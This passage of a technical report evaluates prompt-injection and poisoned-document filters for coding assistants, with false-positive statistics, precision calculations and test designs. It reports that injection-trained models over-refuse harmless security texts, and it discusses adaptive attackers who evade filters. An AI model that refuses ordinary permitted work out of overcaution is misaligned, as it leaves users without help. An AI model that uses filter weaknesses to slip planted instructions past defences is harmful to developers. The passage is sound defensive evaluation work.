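General-purpose models can also act as detectors, but they vary just as widely. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen models whether web pages contained a prompt injection. Each harmless page was a copy of an attacked page without the injection. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4–5% of the harmless pages, GPT-6 Astra 14–15% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 67–71%, depending on the page's format. But the published accuracy figures imply that Opus caught only about 80% of the attacks on HTML pages, compared with 97% for Astra.

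A model may also refuse to judge a page, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on 25–30% of pages in the same test. Its false positive rate on HTML pages was 6.5% when refusals were excluded and 23.6% when they were counted as flags. Anyone building a filter from such a model has to decide how to handle refusals, and treating them as flags could block a lot of security documentation.

Retraining a detector can create new false alarms. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained PromptGuard 2 on attacks planted in text from several sources. The detector's false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%. Recall on the attacks in Wikipedia text also rose, so the detector had probably learned to recognise Wikipedia's style instead of the attacks. A detector trained on poisoned forum answers might block the whole forum for the same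 reason.

### Models that refuse, and the low rates on NotInject

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report even higher rates for language models that had extra training to resist prompt injection. These models are not filters, because they read the whole text themselves and may then refuse to continue.

The test used 61 harmless technical texts containing words such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". Four of the trained models refused between 25% and 71% of these texts. One model refused a text about ignoring whitespace when comparing files in git, a tool that tracks changes to code.

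Li and Zhao split the texts into 30 on general topics and 31 on security, and give separate results for three of the models. One refused about 70% of each group. The other two refused 3% and 7% of the general texts, but 45% and 65% of the security texts. They accepted advice on overriding a timeout but refused advice on bypassing certificate validation during development, which closely resembles the local test in the first table.

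A fifth model, Meta SecAlign, was tested on a separate set of 500 harmless prompts and refused only one (0.2%). The rate rose to 3.6% when Li and Zhao marked the text as outside content, which is how a retrieved page should be passed to such a model.

The 25–71% range shows what can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often it does, because Li and Zhao selected the 61 texts as examples that an ordinary model would accept and a trained one would refuse. The models were also all small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

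By contrast, some recent guard models do very well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them. No model flagged more than 1.8% of the harmless prompts that had one trigger word. Among those with three, LLaDA-Guard flagged 0%, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and Granite 10.6%, the highest rate of the eight.

These low rates are less reassuring than they look, because the guards mainly check for harmful content, such as violence or hate speech. Many prompt injections contain little of it, so the guards can miss them for the same reason they allow a harmless sentence with the word "ignore". In *PIDS-Bench*, a small version of Llama Guard 3, another of these guards, caught only 42% of the attacks. It also flagged 24% of the public security prompts, although the larger version flagged less than 1% of NotInject.

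A detector can also do well on NotInject because it was trained on similar prompts. When Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two collections of attacks, it flagged 65.2% of the NotInject prompts in their test. After they added other NotInject prompts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%. This matches the result for the researchers' own prompts in *PIDS-Bench*.

Raising the threshold was a poor substitute for that training. When Hashmi and colleagues raised it until false positives on NotInject fell to about 5%, one detector caught only 36.9% of the attacks in BIPIA. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge without any special training, did better, wrongly flagging 1.5% of NotInject and catching 75% of the attacks in a separate collection from NVIDIA.

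Adding another detector to a filter tends to raise its false-alarm rate, since each detector wrongly flags some text that the others don't. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), one extra detector increased false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13 out of 339.

### How many flags are correct?

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful documents are. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *b* is the share of documents that are harmful, then:

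```
precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 - b))
```

A recall of 80% with a 10% false positive rate would be fairly good for the code detectors described earlier. But if a filter with those rates were run on the knowledge base from *CodePoisonRAG*, where 0.7% of the documents were poisoned, only about 5% of the documents it flagged would be poisoned.

The share of harmful documents can be much higher among search results. When Lin and colleagues planted one vulnerable function for each request, the Jina retriever returned a vulnerable example 38% of the time. At that rate, out of 10,000 documents, the same filter would flag 3,040 harmful ones and 620 harmless ones, so about 83% of its flags would be correct.

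The table also includes an intermediate case, based on the 50 separate tasks that Gadey and colleagues tried. A poisoned document reached the model in eight of those tasks. Assuming one poisoned document in each of the eight, about 5% of the 150 documents retrieved were poisoned. The last column shows the effect of a lower false positive rate.

| Share of documents that are harmful | Correct flags, 10% false positive rate | Correct flags, 1% false positive rate |
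|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (stored documents) | 5% | 36% |
| 5% (requests the attacker didn't target) | 31% | 82% |
| 38% (targeted requests) | 83% | 98% |

A published precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test documents were harmful. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), which studies prompt injection in retrieval systems, gives an example in which a detector flagged 498 harmful items and 43 harmless ones. The detector's precision was 92%, but 40% of the items tested were harmful. With the same error rates and 0.7% harmful items, precision would be about 11%.

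Even the third row of the table may be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a real assistant, because nobody knows how many of the pages developers retrieve are harmful. If only one text in a thousand contained an attack, about 7% of the texts that the best detector in *PIDS-Bench* flagged would contain one, despite the detector's F1 of 0.988.

Precision matters most to anyone who has to review the flags. The developer's loss doesn't depend on it, because the filter removes a tenth of the harmless documents in every row. If a query returns three harmless documents and the errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one is:

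```
1 - 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 27%
```

The chance of losing at least one of three documents would be 16% at the 5.7% false positive rate of the layered defence described earlier, and 3% at a rate of 1%. But an agent reads far more than three documents, and over 30 results, even a 1% rate gives a 26% chance of losing at least one.

The filter's errors probably aren't independent, since the documents retrieved for one query tend to cover the same topic. If a developer asks about certificate validation, all three documents may contain "bypass" or `verify=False`, and the filter may flag them all. Correlated errors would affect fewer queries but remove more documents from each affected query. At a 10% false positive rate, the filter would remove all three documents in one query out of a thousand if errors were independent, but in one out of ten if it always flagged either all three or none.

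Liu's results fit this pattern. The office tasks produced about 3.5 tool results each, so PIGuard's 29.5% false positive rate would block about 70% of tasks if its errors were independent. It actually blocked 59.8%. The difference may be partly because some tasks have more results than others.

A false alarm does less harm if the first filter only triggers a second check. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* describes this arrangement. Suppose the second check clears 90% of harmless documents and keeps the flag on 95% of harmful ones. The overall false positive rate then falls from 10% to 1%, while recall falls only from 80% to 76%. The slower second check runs on about a tenth of the documents. This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but both could easily flag a harmless security guide.

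### When a lost document matters

Blocking a document matters most when it contains a fact that the model doesn't already know and no other document supplies. The clearest measurements come from medicine. In *The Model Knows Better* (2026), AI systems answered medical questions from records that sometimes included a correct and helpful note. The defence, meant to remove planted claims, kept a note only when the model could confirm it.

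On the hardest questions, accuracy was 37% without the note, 83% with it and 52% with both the note and the defence. A cruder version of the defence, which removed every judgment from suspicious records, lowered accuracy to 40%, eliminating nearly all the note's benefit. On an easier set, one system scored 89% without the note, 98% with it and 93% with the defence added. The losses were on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself.

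The same probably applies to programming, where models depend on retrieved documentation most for less common libraries. A filter that checks pages against the model's knowledge would tend to remove the pages the model needs most.

When a filter blocks a useful document, another can often take its place. If five pages explain how to send a file with the same web framework, removing one makes little difference. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* reports that cleaning the retrieved text lowered the share of questions its system could answer by about 2 percentage points.

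Five pages on the same topic may contain different facts. For example, four tutorials may show how to use a package, while only the vulnerability advisory gives the first version without a known flaw. If the advisory is newer than the model's training data, the model can't supply that version number from memory. If the filter blocks the advisory, the assistant may then install the vulnerable version, even with four correct tutorials available.

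## How should a filter be tested for both missed dangers and wrongful blocks?

A team should test a filter on single documents and then inside the working assistant. The document test measures how many harmful documents the filter catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The assistant test measures how the filter's mistakes affect whether the finished programs are secure and work. No existing benchmark seems to cover both tests for documents fetched from outside, but several supply useful parts.

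### Pairs that differ only in the danger

If the harmful documents in a test are mostly old C code and the harmless ones are mostly modern Python, a filter can score well just by recognising the language. Matched pairs prevent this. For code, each pair has a vulnerable and a fixed version of the same function.

Geng, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected 5,645 such pairs from real projects for *CoQuIR*. In one pair, two versions of a function that generates encryption keys differ only in their default key length. The safe version uses 2,048 bits, and the other uses 1,024, which is too short to be secure today. Geng and colleagues tested retrievers on the pairs by counting how often the secure version got the higher relevance score. Random scoring would get 50%.

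A team can apply the same measure to a filter's danger scores. But in use, the filter must decide on each document, so the team should also record the filter's decisions on both halves of each pair.

| Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed | The filter detected the flaw |
| Flagged | Flagged | It responded to the topic or the style |
| Passed | Passed | It missed the flaw |
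| Passed | Flagged | It responded to something irrelevant, perhaps the added security code |

Some pairs of secure and insecure code come with tests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) uses CWEval, a benchmark with two working solutions for each of its 119 tasks. Only one of the two also passes the task's security test, so researchers can confirm the secure and insecure labels by running the code.

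Pages of advice need pairs too, and the two pages should use nearly the same words.

| Danger | Harmful page | Harmless page |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | Tells readers to set `verify=False` on a live server | Tells readers never to set `verify=False` on a live server |
| Wrong package | Installs a package that nobody has registered | Gives the same steps with the real package |
| Planted instruction | Addresses an instruction to the assistant | Quotes the same instruction in order to explain it |

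The label shouldn't be obvious from anything else in the document, such as a file name that contains "fixed". Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, removed the version history, compiled copies and revealing comments from the projects in their benchmark, LSCBench. To catch badly written security tests, they also pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments. The code was still vulnerable, so a sound test had to fail it. The same method can test a filter, which should flag the vulnerable function whatever its comments contain.

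### Harmless pages from logs and from writers

To estimate how often the filter will wrongly block a page, the team needs a random sample of documents its own assistant retrieved. It can take the sample from retrieval logs after removing passwords and private data. People should still label each document, because a few may be harmful.

A random sample contains few security guides, however. If they make up 1% of retrieved pages, a filter that blocks all of them adds only one percentage point to its overall false positive rate. The team should also write hard benign examples and report the false positive rate on them separately from the rate on the random sample.

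*PIDS-Bench* reports false positive rates separately for two groups of harmless prompts. When the researchers retrained the best detector, nearly all of the reduction in false positives came from the prompts they had written themselves. Pooling the groups would have hidden this, since the combined rate would have fallen from 38% to 18% and looked like a general improvement.

The second person who checked labels for *PIDS-Bench* couldn't see the original labels or any detector's result. This is a good rule for any team, because a reviewer who knows the filter flagged a page may look harder for something wrong with it.

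### The five conditions

In the assistant test, the same model attempts every task under five conditions.

| Condition | What the model reads besides the request |
|---|---|
| A. No retrieval | Nothing |
| B. Clean retrieval | The top results from a knowledge base without known harmful documents |
| C. Clean retrieval with the filter | The same results after filtering |
| D. Poisoned retrieval | The top results after the team has added harmful documents |
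| E. Poisoned retrieval with the filter | Those results after filtering |

Each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| B with A | What retrieval contributes when nobody has poisoned it |
| C with B | What the filter costs when there is nothing to catch |
| D with B | The harm that the poisoned documents add |
| E with D | The harm that the filter prevents |
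| E with C | The harm that still gets through |
| E with A | Whether retrieval is still worth using under attack |

If V is the vulnerability rate and W is the share of programs that work, two fractions summarise the most important results:

```
share of added harm prevented   = (V_D - V_E) / (V_D - V_B)
share of retrieval benefit lost = (W_B - W_C) / (W_B - W_A)
```

By the first measure, the security guidance that Gadey and colleagues tested with CodeLlama prevented 19 of the 54 extra flawed programs, or 35% of the added harm.

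Leaving out a test condition makes the other results harder to interpret. In tests by Abazar and colleagues, Qwen-Coder's Python programs passed a security scan 68.7% of the time without retrieval, 45.0% with poisoned retrieval, and 54.4% with poisoned retrieval and security advice. The advice recovered 9.4 of the 23.7 percentage points lost. But without a figure for clean retrieval alone, we can't tell how much of the 23.7-point drop came from the poison and how much came from retrieving any code at all.

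Retrieval can do harm even when the documents are sound. *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that retrieval improved some results, worsened others, and introduced indentation and type errors that were rare or absent without it.

A test can detect over-blocking only if it includes tasks on which the model does better with documents than without them. In *CodeRAG-Bench*, Wang, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the correct documents for several kinds of task. Its success rate at resolving real GitHub issues rose from 2.3% to 30.7%, but on data-science problems with popular libraries it slipped from 52.7% to 51.2%. Of these two, only the GitHub issues could show the harm done by a wrongful block. Tasks that depend on a particular library version are also suitable. In *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), documentation raised some models' success rates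 on such tasks by up to 10%.

The model, its settings and the number of documents should stay the same across tests. When the filter removes a document, the test should fill the gap the same way the real product would. The team should also log whether each poisoned document reached the search results, whether the filter flagged it, and whether the flaw appeared in the program. Without these records, a filter could get credit for stopping documents that the retriever never returned.

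For an agent, the log should also show which files it opened, because blocking a page has no effect on a run in which the agent wouldn't have read it. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) found that agents opened none of the relevant files in 27–35% of the logged tasks.

### Scoring security and function together

A program that does nothing passes every security check, as Shi and Zhang point out. A filter that removes all the useful documents could therefore appear to make the assistant safer.

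Lunghi and colleagues saw a similar effect when DeepSeek-V4.1-flash received analyser alerts while writing web applications for *BaxBench* (2025). The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| Measure | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a successful attack | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Applications that worked | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Applications that worked and were secure | 38.9% | 28.6% |
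| Secure share of the working applications | 59.0% | 59.6% |

The alerts made the applications safer by the first measure but made almost no difference by the last. However, developers got fewer applications they could safely use, because many of those that resisted attack had stopped working.

The main score should therefore be the share of all tasks that end in a working and secure program. The share of working programs that are secure is harder to compare between conditions, because each condition leaves a different set of working programs. For this reason, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) treats that measure as descriptive only.

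If the model attempts each task several times, the team also has to decide how many attempts count. Santos de Moura and colleagues use this formula, where n is the number of attempts at a task, b is the number that are both working and secure, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n:

```
score at k = average over tasks of 1 - C(n - b, k) / C(n, k)
```

This gives the chance that at least one of k attempts is good. If 10 of 100 attempts at a task are good, the score is 10% at k = 1 and 99.9% at k = 50. Developers usually accept the first program they get, so k = 1 is the right choice for testing a filter.

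### What existing benchmarks provide

The best recent security benchmarks run the finished code. *BaxBench* combines 28 kinds of web application with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 98 tasks based on Alibaba's software. Security experts wrote the tests, and an LLM judges the cases that tests can't settle.

LSCBench has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, an agent has to write a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project as separate tasks, and the requests don't mention security. Five experts rewrote the tests for the publicly known flaws, partly because some of the original tests only inspected the source text, so a program could pass by including the right comments. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 25.1% of its programs both working and secure.

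That low score limits LSCBench's usefulness for testing filters. A poisoned document can add a flaw only to a program that would otherwise have been secure, and at most a quarter of LSCBench's tasks have a program that is both working and secure. CWEval is less limited in this way, since about 66% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs on its shorter tasks met both conditions.

RealSec-bench, by Wang and colleagues, compares results with and without retrieval, which makes it closer to the five conditions. Retrieval sometimes helped the code work correctly but barely improved its security. However, the retrieved code came from the same project, and even the best model's programs worked only 16% of the time. Over half of the tasks concern a single weakness, log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's log.

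Other benchmarks test retrieval itself. *ContextBench* (2026) uses 1,136 tasks to measure whether agents find the code they need and how much irrelevant code they collect. *Agent Retrieval Bench* includes 50 cases with no right file and 32 in which the agent gets the wrong project. These cases could show whether a system can handle losing its best result to a filter.

| Benchmark | Useful for a filter test | Missing |
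|---|---|---|
| CWEval, Santos de Moura and colleagues | Secure and insecure solutions, with tests | Retrieval, longer programs |
| *BaxBench* | Whole applications, with real attacks | Retrieval |
| *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* | Expert tests in five languages | Clean and poisoned documents |
| LSCBench, Wu and colleagues | Real flaws in programs of three sizes | Retrieval, since agents have no network access |
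| RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues | Security and function, with and without retrieval | Outside pages, poisoned documents |
| CodeRAG-Bench, Wang and colleagues | No documents, correct documents and retrieved documents | A security score |
| *GitChameleon 2.0* | Tasks that depend on documentation | A security score |
| *ContextBench* and *Agent Retrieval Bench* | Measures of what agents retrieve | Harmful documents |
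| *CoQuIR* | Thousands of vulnerable and fixed pairs | Web pages, filters |

A sensible first test could use CWEval to check for code flaws and *GitChameleon 2.0* to measure the harm from lost documentation. The team would have to add its own web pages, package names and planted instructions. Some tasks should be new, because models may have seen the public ones during training. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to generate applications, tests and attacks, though people should check the results before relying on them.

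### How many documents and tasks are enough?

A filter that makes no mistakes in a small test may still make many in use. If it wrongly blocks none of n harmless pages, the highest false positive rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

```
upper bound = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

| Harmless pages, none blocked | Upper bound on false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 61 | 4.8% |
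| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Li and Zhao's set of harmless technical texts had only 61 items, so even if a filter wrongly blocked none of them, its true rate of wrongful blocks could still be near 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 pages if the filter makes no mistakes and about 475 if it makes one.

These bounds assume independent pages, but a filter's errors on pages from one website are probably correlated. With groups of m pages whose results have a correlation of c, the sample is worth roughly this many independent pages:

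```
effective size = n / (1 + (m - 1) × c)
```

If the team takes ten pages from each of 30 sites and the correlation between pages from the same site is 0.5, the 300 pages give about as much information as 55 independent pages, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Repeated attempts at one programming task have the same problem. Santos de Moura and colleagues generated 100 programs per task from each model and grouped the results by task when testing for differences.

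For an attack success rate, the team needs an interval rather than an upper bound. One standard choice, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of attempts n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

```
centre     = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × sqrt(p(1-p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

The lowest attack success rate that Gadey and colleagues measured against CodeGuarder was 40% (34 of 85). The formula gives a centre of 0.404 and a half-width of 0.102, for an interval from about 0.30 to 0.51. This interval accounts only for sampling error, and the second LLM judge's figure of 61% is well outside it. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 370 tasks.

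Results for individual types of weakness are much less certain. All five command-injection attacks on CodeLlama succeeded without a defence, but the confidence interval for that success rate is 57% to 100%.

Running two filters on the same tasks makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose attacks succeed on 34 of 85 tasks with one filter and on 26 of 85 with another. If each filter were tested on different tasks, a gap this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). If both were tested on the same tasks, the team can use McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks where the filters gave different results. If the results differ on ten tasks and the second filter does better on nine of them, p is 0.02. If they differ on 30 and the second filter does better on 19, p is 0.20 again. Lunghi and colleagues used this test, with a correction for making many comparisons.

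### Setting the threshold

A team that tries many thresholds on its test data and reports the best one will overstate how well the filter works. The team needs one set of documents for training, another for choosing the threshold, and a third for the final test, which it leaves untouched until everything else is final. Copies and rewordings of a document should all go into the same set, as they did in *PIDS-Bench*.

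*PIDS-Bench* chose each threshold on separate data and then froze it. The chosen threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs of its best detector that differed only in their random starting points. A threshold chosen for one version of a filter may be useless for the next, so the team should choose a new one after every retraining.

They picked the threshold with the best F1 score, but a coding assistant's threshold should reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, the team could take the threshold with the highest recall among those that wrongly block no more than 1% of logged pages. The limit can differ by danger, since a developer may accept more false alarms about unknown packages than about ordinary code samples.

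### Scoring with something other than the filter

If a filter uses Semgrep to choose which documents to block, its test shouldn't also use Semgrep to judge whether the finished programs are secure. The filter removes the patterns that Semgrep recognises, so Semgrep's alerts could fall even if other flaws remain. Lunghi and colleagues saw this when they used analysers to guide models on the RiskyPy benchmark. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an LLM judge confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

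Switching to another analyser may not be enough, since Semgrep and Bandit share rules for many common patterns. Attacking the running program gives the most convincing evidence. Where that isn't possible, the team may need an LLM judge. *TOSSS* (2026) objects to such judges in principle, because a security benchmark is meant to test whether language models are reliable about security.

A judge can still be useful if people check it. For RealSec-bench, Wang and colleagues reviewed 89 CodeQL alerts by hand and found that only 44.9% were correct. After a group of language models filtered the alerts, 81.7% of those left were correct, and 98% of the real flaws remained. But the models reviewed only code that CodeQL had flagged, so code with a flaw that CodeQL missed still counted as secure.

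Two people should label a sample of programs from all five conditions without knowing which condition produced each one. If they often disagree, the team needs a clearer definition of "secure". In the study by Lunghi and colleagues, the judge matched the experts on 84.9% of the programs where the two experts agreed.

The labels also let the team correct for the judge's mistakes. If the judge has recall r and false positive rate f, then:

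```
true vulnerability rate = (reported rate - f) / (r - f)
```

Suppose r is 80%, f is 15%, and the judge reports vulnerability rates of 48% without the filter and 29% with it. The corrected rates are 51% and 22%, so the filter's real effect is a reduction of 29 percentage points instead of 19. This correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both conditions, which is why the sample should include every condition.

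A filter that calls a language model should also be compared with a baseline that has the same budget. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) compared 66 techniques for improving generated code with the simple method of generating several programs and keeping the top one in a ranking based largely on an analyser. Only one technique clearly beat this method, and 22 did clearly worse. A fair baseline for a filter might spend the same money on checking the finished program.

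### Attackers who know about the filter

Gadey and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's defences, and *PIDS-Bench* used a fixed set of attacks. Such tests are a reasonable start, but filters do much worse against attackers who adapt to them.

The team should therefore freeze the filter and ask people who didn't build it to attack it. The team could give them only a description of the filter in one round, and a working copy with its scores in another. The attacks should run on an isolated copy of the system and use harmless stand-ins for real damage, such as a package that only records its own installation. Nobody should publish the test documents on the open web, where other people's assistants could retrieve them.

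The team must report the number of attempts allowed beside the result. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The team should count an attack on a target as successful if any attempt within the limit succeeds, and keep these results separate from those for fixed attacks.

After the builders fix a weakness, the attackers should try again, because blocking the known examples doesn't show that the filter can stop new ones. The team should also repeat the test on harmless pages, since a fix can easily make the filter block more of them.

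### From silent running to daily use

Before the filter blocks anything in the product, it should run silently. It scores every retrieved document and records what it would have done, but the assistant still gets all the documents. This shows how often the filter would interfere and how much time it adds. Existing protections should stay on, because the silent filter doesn't stop anything.

Reviewers can then check the documents the filter would have blocked. Suppose the assistant retrieves 100,000 documents in a week and the filter flags 1,000. Reviewers could check a random sample of 300 flagged documents to estimate the share of correct flags to within about six percentage points.

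Checking for missed dangers is much harder. If reviewers read 300 of the 99,000 unflagged documents and find nothing harmful, up to 1% of all the unflagged documents, or 990, could still be harmful. Live review therefore can't replace testing the filter on documents known to be harmful. The team can repeat that test regularly by adding such documents to an isolated copy of the knowledge base.

It makes sense to turn on blocking one reason at a time, starting with the reasons reviewers most often confirm. The others can stay as warnings until the evidence improves.

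Once blocking is on, the team should track how often developers override it, broken down by reason, source and filter version. A sudden rise for one documentation site may mean the site's layout has changed and the filter is now blocking safe pages. But an override doesn't prove the filter was wrong, since a developer in a hurry may release a harmful page. Reviewers should check a sample of both overridden and accepted blocks.

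A low override rate can also be misleading, because developers can't override a block they never notice. The team should look for indirect signs of wrongful blocks, such as repeated searches or tasks that fail more often after a block. When reviewers confirm a mistake, they can add the document to a test set that every new version of the filter has to pass. That set has to stay separate from the final test data, because the filter's builders will have seen its documents.

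A new model can change the results even if the filter stays the same. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 types of weakness that models handled worst. The team should therefore repeat the five conditions whenever it changes the model, the retriever or the filter.
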